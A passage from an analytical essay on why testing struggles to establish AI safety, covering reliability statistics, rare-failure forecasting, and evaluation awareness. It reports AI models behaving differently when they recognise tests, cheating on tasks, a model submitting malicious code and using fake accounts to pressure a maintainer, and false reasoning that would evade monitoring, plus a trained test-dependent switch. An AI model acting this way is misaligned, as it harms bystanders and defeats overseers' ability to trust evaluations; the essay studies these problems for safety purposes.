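2. By Bayes' rule, the assessor should now weight each rate in proportion to that probability. For the weights to add up to one, the weight of λ has to be *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀).
3. The chance of surviving *t* more hours is the average of e^(−λ*t*) over all rates, using these weights:

∫₀^∞ e^(−λ*t*) × *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

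After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 1,000 / 2,000, or 50%. The chance of a million more is 1,000 / 1,001,000, or about 0.1%. For a 50% chance of a billion more clean hours, the assessor would need to have watched a billion already, which would take about 114,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that equal weights are unrealistic, since they treat absurdly high failure rates as seriously as low ones. Real assessors know something about how the developers built the program, but nearly all of their confidence has to come from this knowledge rather than from the test. In one example, an assessor sees 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that the program has a 50% chance of lasting a million. The assessor must have put that chance at about 46% before the test began, so the test added only about four percentage points.

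### Testing for a million years

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA using a different statistical method. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or an average of one failure every ten billion hours. A tester with one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

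Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli took data from six programs whose failure rates had fallen with each repair, and assumed that the trend would continue. Testers would then need between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, to find the last fault they had to remove. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving faults that rarely appear and whose removal barely improves the program. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long test would reveal it.

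Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing can cover over a million years of operation. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to it.

### Methods, redundancy and proof

If testing cannot supply the confidence, it has to come from somewhere else. Littlewood and Strigini went through the candidates.

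One is the record of the development method. Suppose a method has produced *n* products and all of them met their reliability target. If the assessor started by considering every success rate equally likely, the probability that the next product will also meet the target is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

If all ten of a developer's earlier products met the target, the probability that the next one will is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that it falls short. Reaching 99% takes 98 successes without a failure. These estimates are probably optimistic, because they assume that the new project is like the old ones, and nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are. Few developers could even show that their earlier products had met such a target.

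Redundancy works well for hardware. In software, it means having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million executions and run once a second. The chance that a majority fails together is about one in a hundred million per hour if their failures are independent, but could be as high as one in a hundred if they are not. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this can happen even if the teams never share a mistake, because some inputs are hard for every team.

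Engineers could measure how often the versions fail together, but for a very reliable system this takes as long as testing the whole system. Guessing the rate instead is dangerous. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

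Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce errors in proofs, but not to close the gap between a formal description and reality. They thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, though in 1993 they knew of no such problems.

An assessor can use the record of the method as a starting belief and then update it with the results of a long test. The combined evidence is stronger than either piece alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the gain would not be dramatic, because the starting belief is only moderately strong.

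### A limit AI shares with other software

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed their argument two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that its basic message still held. Requirements had become even stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British reactor, had needed a failure probability of one in ten million per demand, while a proposed new reactor design called for one in a billion. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but after a billion simulated hours, the main doubt is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results does so correctly.

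They also corrected a common misreading of their work. Other writers had credited them with a fixed limit on how reliable anyone could show software to be, often a failure probability of one in 10,000 or 100,000. They had never set such a limit, and they called it absurd to apply the same one to all systems. The reliability an assessor can support depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget for tests. They now put more weight on treating confidence in a claim as separate from the claim itself. They also put more weight on evidence that a program has no faults at all, which is the kind Rushby's model of airliners relies on.

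The derivation of *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*) uses only a length of time and the absence of failures, so it applies to both flight-control code and language models. Nobody can demonstrate a billion failure-free hours in advance for either. Rejecting advanced AI because no test could establish such a record would therefore mean rejecting modern airliners too.

This is a weak defence of AI, however, because Littlewood and Strigini objected that airliner regulators demanded an extremely low failure rate and then accepted weaker evidence when nobody could demonstrate it. They preferred to design the systems around the software so that safety doesn't depend on the software being nearly perfect. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety systems. For AI, this approach would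 mean never making a model's good behaviour the only barrier to a disaster. It wouldn't work if the AI could defeat the other barriers.

### Bounds within reach

Testing works much better for establishing a modest bound on the failure rate. If a system fails independently with probability *p* on each trial, it passes *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *n* gives roughly *n* = 3/*p*. So after *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 3,000 clean trials support a bound of one in 1,000.

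| Bound on the failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 6.9 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 6.9 billion |

Cutting the remaining doubt from 5% to 0.1% takes little more than twice as many failure-free trials, while lowering the bound on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many. A single failure in 3,000 trials weakens the 95% bound from one in 1,000 to about one in 630.

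Strictly, 95% confidence means that a system failing at or above the stated rate would pass the test at most 5% of the time. An assessor who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely can also reasonably be 95% confident that the system's true failure rate is below the stated one. An assessor who already had good reason to suspect the system should be less confident.

AI researchers use the same arithmetic. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates systems trained by trial and error, calculates that about 45 episodes of a simulated task without a failure show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that critics of safety benchmarks overlook how much the benchmarks can establish. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without giving one, and the benchmark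 AdvBench has 520 prompts. It is harder to distinguish that model from one that gives harmful answers half as often, because 138 prompts without a harmful answer only double the odds in favour of the safer model, and raising them tenfold takes 458.

Bounds like these are useful when a failure does limited damage or something else can catch it. They give little assurance that a system will run without failure at scale. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has completed 3,000 trials without failure has about a 0.3% chance of completing the next million without one. To show that a system meets Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one in ten million per year, the rule of three would require about thirty million years of failure-free operation.

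### What counts as a trial

The rule of three assumes that the system's behaviour is stable, that the test inputs represent real use and that the trials are independent. Running more trials does not make any of these assumptions more likely to be true, so a calculated confidence of 99.9% can be far too high.

A model's behaviour can be stable even if its answers vary. A model that picks its words partly at random still has a definite failure rate, as long as the randomness is the same in the test and in use. But testers can easily miscount failures if they try each prompt only once. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often the small open model Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are). A single answer matched the majority of the 20 only 92.5% of the time, so testers who ask once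 would misjudge about one prompt in thirteen. If the developer changes the temperature, retrains the model or gives it new tools, the old failure rate may no longer apply.

Representative inputs are harder to get. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure measured in one environment to another. If a model passes every test in AdvBench, that puts an upper bound on its estimated failure rate for similar requests, but real attackers keep trying new ones. Developers can make tests more representative by using real traffic. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports that replaying users' conversations and simulating deployments measure misbehaviour more accurately. Even with realistic inputs, a system that can recognise a test may behave differently in use.

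Trials that are too similar aren't independent, since testing 3,000 rewordings of one request may reveal hardly more than testing one. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had published. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and in a Google report attempts ranged from 5 to 30 per task. None of these counts can be used directly in a formula that assumes independent trials. A reported "0%" without the number of trials is even less informative, because it may be rounded. The audit covered one early document per developer, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

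### Forecasting from the worst cases observed

Counting failures treats every harmless answer alike, although some came much closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used this difference to predict failures that had not yet happened. For each query, the researchers measured the probability that the model would produce a harmful output. A query that has produced only refusals may still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful output, and researchers can often calculate a probability this small directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

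They then look at how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and assume that the highest scores rise by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in queries. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. A test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly show no failure, even though the forecast for 100,000 includes a query that would cause a failure one time in ten.

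Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using 100,000 queries written by another model. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. Some misses were large, so the average error was a factor of about 50. Their method fitted a line to the highest scores. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

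The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. For these, the researchers varied the instructions a business might give the model. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one.

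This improves on the rule of three, but it estimates the risk rather than bounding it. The forecasts come without margins of error, and an assessor who relied on them would have underestimated the risk about a third of the time. Jones and colleagues tested them only on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, with queries from the same source. They expect the trend to hold for billions of queries, but checking this would be too expensive.

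The essential assumption is that the tail is smooth, meaning that the rarest failures are more extreme versions of failures the test nearly produced. This may be true of failures caused by an attacker's slightly better wording, but not of those caused by a hidden trigger. If one query in ten million contains a phrase that makes the model behave completely differently, the ten worst of a thousand ordinary queries provide no evidence of it.

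### Making rare failures common

Another approach is to make failures more frequent and then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering a model's internal signals to create an unsafe version. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer to some query one time in ten, and the original model is a million times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's failure probability is then about 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or one in ten million, and a thousand samples from the unsafe version are enough to estimate it. This method, called importance sampling, gives too low an estimate if the original can fail in a way that the unsafe version almost never does.

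The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has compared several such methods. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested them on estimating how often a small model produces a particular token, which is a word or part of a word. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes the set-up. The models had one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had enough computing power for about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

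Importance sampling, which chooses inputs that make the target token more likely, did best. The other main method records the model's final internal state on ordinary inputs, splits each state into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,000 recorded states into over four billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the token. It did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. Its advantage is that it doesn't require finding an input that triggers the failure, which may be practically impossible if the trigger works like a password.

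Recombining the parts is valid only if they vary independently. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the parts don't, which tends to make the method overestimate rare events. They also criticised the earlier comparison for adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Their own method reaches a rare event in stages, so that a one-in-a-million event becomes six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, it beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, as they should for a catastrophe, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

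All these experiments concern a single token from a tiny model. The failures that matter for advanced AI involve long sequences of actions and are much harder to define precisely enough to estimate.

### Estimating without running the model

ARC's larger aim is to calculate a network's probability of failure from its weights, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. This approach relies on the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that a calculation from the network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well.

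Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for one simple case. They used randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. Starting from the known distribution of the inputs, their algorithm calculates the averages of the first layer's signals, how those signals vary together, and some finer features of their distribution. It then does the same for each later layer through to the output.

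The algorithm was tested on rare events in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, its typical error was below 30%, while sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than always guessing zero. The algorithm did better than the other methods until the events were almost a hundred times rarer than that. It did less well on deeper networks, and its most elaborate version did worse than sampling in an eight-layer test of average outputs.

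None of this works yet for a trained network, because training creates specific patterns in the weights and the algorithm's approximations ignore most of them. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes random networks as the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, from each stage of training to the next, to be much harder. Reading the finished weights may not be enough, because cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each pattern as it forms.

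In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from the summer of 2026, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". If the group succeeded, the tail would no longer need to be smooth, because the calculation could cover triggers that no test had found. The inputs would still need to be representative, because ARC intends to learn from samples what people ask a model to do. The calculation would also need a mathematical definition of a catastrophe, and the researcher says the group has recently spent very little time on that problem.

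## When a safe and an unsafe system pass the same tests

A test can distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones only if the two tend to behave differently during it. If they behave the same, repeating the test doesn't help. Any finite record of good behaviour is consistent with bad behaviour later, for bridges as well as AI. But an AI system might also behave well because someone is testing it.

### Finite data and endless hypotheses

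In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Saying that it always has so far doesn't justify it, because that already treats the past as a guide to the future. In 1955, Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem with an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that people examine before that date is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" implies that the rest are green, while "all emeralds are grue" implies that they are blue. Similarly, a perfect safety record up to today fits both "this system is safe" and "this system is safe until midnight and harmful afterwards".

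David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning, from the 1990s, show that if every possible pattern of behaviour is given equal weight, no method of learning from tested inputs predicts the responses to untested ones better than any other. Suppose a system has ten possible inputs and responds to each either safely or harmfully, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. After safe responses to nine of the inputs, two patterns remain, one safe on the tenth input and one harmful. An assessor who weighted all the patterns equally would put the chance of harm on the tenth input at 50%, the same as before the test.

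Nobody has to use equal weights. Engineers testing a bridge don't use them, because physics lets them infer from the loads they try how the bridge will respond to others. Equal weights are wrong for language models too, since they imply that a model trained on some questions would do no better than chance on new ones, but models answer new questions well. Still, engineers understand steel far better than anyone understands which habits a trained network will carry over to new situations, so an assessor of AI has weaker grounds for choosing the weights.

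### Arvan's argument against verifying alignment

The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, argues that underdetermination of this kind makes it impossible to verify alignment, meaning that a model reliably pursues the goals its developers intended. His argument has three steps:

1. Language models are so complex that researchers have to infer what a model has learned largely from its outputs and the activity of its network.
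2. Any finite set of observations that fits an aligned interpretation also fits infinitely many misaligned ones, such as those on which the misbehaviour starts at some later time.
3. Researchers therefore can't know whether a model has learned a misaligned interpretation "until after" it misbehaves.

The article, which appeared in Scientific American, concludes that safety testing can at best create an illusion that developers have solved the problem.

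The second step is correct, but the number of hypotheses doesn't determine how probable they are. Suppose an assessor assigns a 1% chance to a system turning harmful on some future day, with half of that on day 1, a quarter on day 2, an eighth on day 3 and so on. There are infinitely many hypotheses here in which the system is misaligned, but their total probability is still 1%. After ten harmless days, that total falls to about 0.001%. The argument shows that observation can't make anyone certain a system is safe, which is also true of a bridge, but it doesn't rule out gaining confidence from observation.

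Arvan's first step does point to a real difference, because an assessor of AI has no equivalent of physics for dismissing strange hypotheses. How much this matters depends on which strange hypotheses deserve weight. Nothing about a bridge connects its collapse to the end of the inspection, but if there were some reason to expect an AI system to turn harmful only once testing ended, ten harmless days of testing would leave the 1% unchanged.

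### Behaving well because of the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars provide a precedent. In 2015, American regulators announced that the company had programmed them to recognise an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which barely moves while a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The cars used their full emission controls during the test but emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the excess, which researchers discovered by measuring exhaust from cars on the road.

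Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch deliberately, but an AI model might acquire one in training without anybody intending it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses what tests can establish about such a model. It describes a system by its policy, π(*a* | *h*, *z*), the probability that the system takes action *a* given the interaction so far, *h*, and a signal *z* that it can observe. The system is evaluation-aware if its policy depends on a signal that carries any information about whether a test is under way. It need not have a concept of a test or an intention to deceive. The definition covers a model that hides its aims from testers, but also one that copes badly with unfamiliar formatting, if the formatting differs between test and use.

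The theorem has three assumptions:

- Testers observe the system's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible policies include some that depend on the signal.
- Two different hypotheses about the system's alignment predict the same behaviour in every interaction the test covers, and different behaviour elsewhere.

So no analysis of the test results can tell the two hypotheses apart. The probability of a test record is the probability of the testers' inputs multiplied by the probability of the system's responses to them. The procedure for choosing inputs is the same under both hypotheses, and so, by assumption, are the probabilities of the responses. Each possible record therefore has the same probability whichever hypothesis is true.

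The third assumption comes close to stating the conclusion, so the proof is short, and whether the conclusion holds for real systems depends on whether they satisfy the assumptions. The first and third assumptions would be enough to prove it. The signal adds a reason why further testing may not help. Testers can remove doubt about a single untested input by adding it to the test. But if a system misbehaves whenever the signs of a test are missing, they can keep adding inputs without ever finding a failure, as long as each new test carries those signs.

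Santos-Grueiro illustrates how a safe and an unsafe system can pass the same tests with a simulated agent that crosses a ten-by-ten grid containing deadly lava. The safe bridge always has visible guardrails in the test, but only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%.

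### A language model trained to switch

To show that a language model can have such a policy, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to answer the same prompts differently depending on the standing instructions above them. It had to output the label REFUSE if the instructions said it was under evaluation and COMPLY if they said it was deployed. The labels stood in for behaviour, and the experiment involved no harmful content. Training used about 1,500 examples and one graphics processor. On prompts it had never seen, the model gave the right label 100% of the time in both conditions.

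The switch depended heavily on the exact wording. Santos-Grueiro tested 2,880 further cases with reworded instructions, half implying evaluation and half implying deployment. The model gave the right label in 459 of them (15.9%) and neither label in two thirds. The reworded deployment instructions produced COMPLY once in 1,440 attempts.

Santos-Grueiro offers the experiment as an answer to people who expect training to favour simple policies over ones with a hidden condition, but it is only a partial answer because training rewarded the condition directly in every example. The experiment shows that a model can easily learn to switch when taught to, but not how often ordinary training produces a switch. Testers who varied the wording of the evaluation instructions would also soon have noticed something odd, because the model produced no valid label in 982 of the 1,440 reworded cases. A more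 capable model might respond to the meaning of the instructions and give no such clue.

Santos-Grueiro notes that compliant behaviour does not imply deception and that tests remain useful for finding failures. But passing a test shows only that a system belongs to the class of systems that would pass it, and more tests of the same recognisable kind cannot narrow that class down to the safe ones.

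### Three hypotheses and a thousand clean tests

The theorem contains no probabilities, like the evasion theorem for self-modifying systems. To see what it implies for confidence, suppose an assessor considers three hypotheses about a new system:

- It is safe and never fails a test. Probability 60%.
- It is openly unsafe and fails 1% of tests. Probability 30%.
- It is test-dependent, meaning that it behaves perfectly in tests and harmfully in use. Probability 10%.

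The system then passes *n* independent tests. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is safe becomes

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.1).

After 1,000 clean tests, 0.99ⁿ is about 0.00004, so the openly unsafe hypothesis is practically eliminated. Confidence in safety has risen from 60% to 0.6 / 0.7, or about 86%, and stays there however long testing continues. The probability that the system is test-dependent has also risen, from 10% to 14%, because the probability once assigned to the openly unsafe hypothesis is now divided between the two that remain.

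The result changes if a test-dependent system sometimes fails a test. If it fails one test in 1,000, the final 0.1 in the formula becomes 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

| Clean tests | Safe, if a test-dependent system never slips | Test-dependent | Safe, if it slips once in 1,000 tests | Test-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 100 | 74% | 12% | 75% | 11% |
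| 1,000 | 86% | 14% | 94% | 6% |
| 5,000 | 86% | 14% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If a test-dependent system never slips, a clean test is equally probable whether the system is safe or test-dependent. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, and the odds between the two remain at six to one. A ratio very close to 1 is nearly as bad in practice. If a test-dependent system slips once in a million tests, it takes about 5.1 million clean tests to reduce the probability of test-dependence to 0.1%.

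Requiring adequate confidence instead of proof doesn't help an assessor whose evidence would look the same whether the system is safe or unsafe, just as it didn't help the inspector whose contractor could forge every report about a bridge. The most confidence the assessor can reach depends entirely on what they believed before testing. Suppose a test-dependent system would certainly cause a disaster, and the decision requires a probability of disaster below one in ten thousand. If the assessor gives the safe hypothesis a 60% probability before testing, the test-dependent one must start below about 0.006% to meet that requirement, and no number of these tests can justify so low a figure.

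Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers only behaviour in tests, however, so other kinds of evidence may still change the odds.

### How often frontier models recognise tests

The AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, calls tests for misalignment "still nascent". It explains that these tests have to determine whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, which is much harder than determining what the model can do.

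Current models often recognise tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, while being tested on finding obscure facts on the web, worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used tools for reading a model's internal states to examine automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figures for three slightly older models were between 32% and 36%.

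A safe model may also notice that it is in a test, say so and behave just as it would elsewhere, as Anthropic asks of Claude in its published principles. Recognising a test therefore doesn't by itself make a system test-dependent. The important quantity is how much behaviour changes, and cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting neither the direction nor the size of the change for Mythos 5.2.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured such a change in a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release counterpart of Mythos 5.2. The task offered an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference, with 57% of runs without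 it and 53% with it. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, Fable 5.2 still cheated. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it concerns one sentence in one artificial task.

Even so, a tester who used the labelled version would have underestimated the cheating rate in the unlabelled one by a factor of about five. The likelihood ratio would not have been 1, however, because a model that cheats in 7% of tests has a 97% chance of cheating at least once in fifty independent runs.

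### The UK replay study

The most detailed evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when UK AISI tested the hacking skills of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, in an exercise that gave it access to both a simulated network and the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, it called the people it was attacking "personas".

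*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports the institute's replay of this case. The researchers restarted the run just before the model submitted the code and had it continue from a summary of its work so far, as long-running agents normally do. A simulator without internet access produced the results of its actions. The researchers added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In separate copies, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

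After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it still attacked in every run with all 16 additions. It attacked in three of 25 runs even when the summary also had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Testing these models only by asking them questions would therefore have been misleading about what they do, whether or not they recognised the questions as a test.

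Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
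| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The GPT models are OpenAI's and the others are Anthropic's. A perfect record can have little to do with safety. GPT-5.5 had one, but judging by its reasoning, it mostly stopped because the attack was too difficult.

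The newer Anthropic models had a lower attack rate than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in 2% of runs, and identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked about it afterwards. Either better alignment or better recognition of tests would produce a low attack rate, so Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the drop to alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

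Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack because it thinks nobody will get hurt. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. The researchers still advise testers to treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment. In the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real person while stating that the person was simulated, and its reasons for saying so were poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too.

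### Tests that look like real use

If a system behaves badly only when it sees no signs of a test, testers can try to remove the signs. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much difference the remaining signs can make. Let *I* be the mutual information between everything the system observes and whether it is in a test or in use, with the two equally likely beforehand. *I* is zero if the observations give nothing away, and it grows as they become more revealing. Let *V* be the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any kind of action. Then

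*V* ≤ √(2*I*).

If the signs leak 0.005 nats of information, *V* is at most 0.1, so a system that never does harm in the test does harm in at most 10% of real cases. Unlike a limit based on the number of clean tests, this one also holds for systems that would exploit any sign they could find.

The limit is much less useful for rare disasters. To guarantee that the probability of harm rises by no more than one in a million, testers would have to keep the leak below 5 × 10⁻¹³, which no practical experiment could confirm. The limit describes the worst case, and a real system may use only a small part of the information available to it, but an assessor would need separate evidence of that.

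Realistic tests also become harder to build as models improve. Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of their replay because it recognised the simulation too often, even though the scenario came from a real incident. Statements that the environment was simulated were more common in GPT-5.6 Sol's outputs than in GPT-5.5's, and more common still in GPT-6 Astra's. Developers could instead make real use resemble a test, for instance by including the same sentence about benchmarks in every prompt, but a system might learn to ignore that sentence and rely on other signs of a test.

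### Evidence from inside the model

Two systems that behave identically in a test may still compute their behaviour differently. Santos-Grueiro shows that this internal difference is enough to tell them apart in principle. If some internal state is more probable in a test-dependent system than in a safe one, observing that state is evidence that the system is test-dependent, because the likelihood ratio differs from 1.

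Suppose a tool for reading internal states raises an alarm for 90% of test-dependent systems and 5% of safe ones. In the earlier example, the odds were stuck at six to one in favour of safety. If the tool raises no alarm, the odds improve by a factor of 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5, to 57 to one, and confidence in safety rises from 86% to 98%. If the tool catches only 10% of test-dependent systems, the absence of an alarm raises confidence by less than one percentage point. Running the tool again on the same system would add little in either case, because it would probably miss whatever it missed the first time.

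The value of the evidence therefore depends on how often the tool misses a test-dependent system. Researchers can estimate this by building such systems, as Santos-Grueiro did, and seeing how many the tool catches. But a tool that catches these may miss a system that became test-dependent in ordinary training. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues that studying a model's mechanisms can reveal deceptive reasoning that behavioural tests overlook, and lists the main obstacles as scale, uncertainty about the findings and a poor match between a network's internal representations and human concepts. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools can support strong guarantees.

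The internal readings for Mythos 5.2 mainly show recognition of the test, which also occurs in safe systems, so these readings do little to distinguish safe from unsafe systems. A more informative experiment is to suppress the internal signs of recognition and repeat the test. If the model then misbehaves more often, its good behaviour depended on them. If its behaviour doesn't change, the test-dependent hypothesis becomes less likely, provided that the model had no other way of recognising the test.

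A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal activity but less trustworthy. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on written reasoning, though they acknowledged that it came from the system they were investigating and that they had no clear way to verify it. In a separate incident that Anthropic investigated, false justifications in Mythos 5's reasoning would probably have kept the company's monitoring system from flagging the model's behaviour.

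Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that developers can't meaningfully predict misaligned behaviour, and struggle to rule it out, because they don't understand how their models work internally. He adds that this lack of understanding also makes it hard to find definitive evidence that the danger exists. An assessor who can't see inside a model is therefore short of evidence both that it is safe and that it is unsafe.

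### Evidence from training

The assessor gave the test-dependent hypothesis 10% as a judgement about how often training produces such systems. Evidence about training can change that figure without any test of the finished model. If it fell to 1% while the safe hypothesis stayed at 60%, the most confidence that clean tests could justify would rise from 86% to 98%.

An assessor might check whether training rewarded good behaviour in recognisable tests and bad behaviour elsewhere. The Llama experiment did this explicitly. Ordinary training could do something similar by accident if, for example, developers punished cheating in obvious traps and rewarded finished work everywhere else. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training that favours completing the task contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour, but they call their evidence indirect because they had no detailed information about the training.

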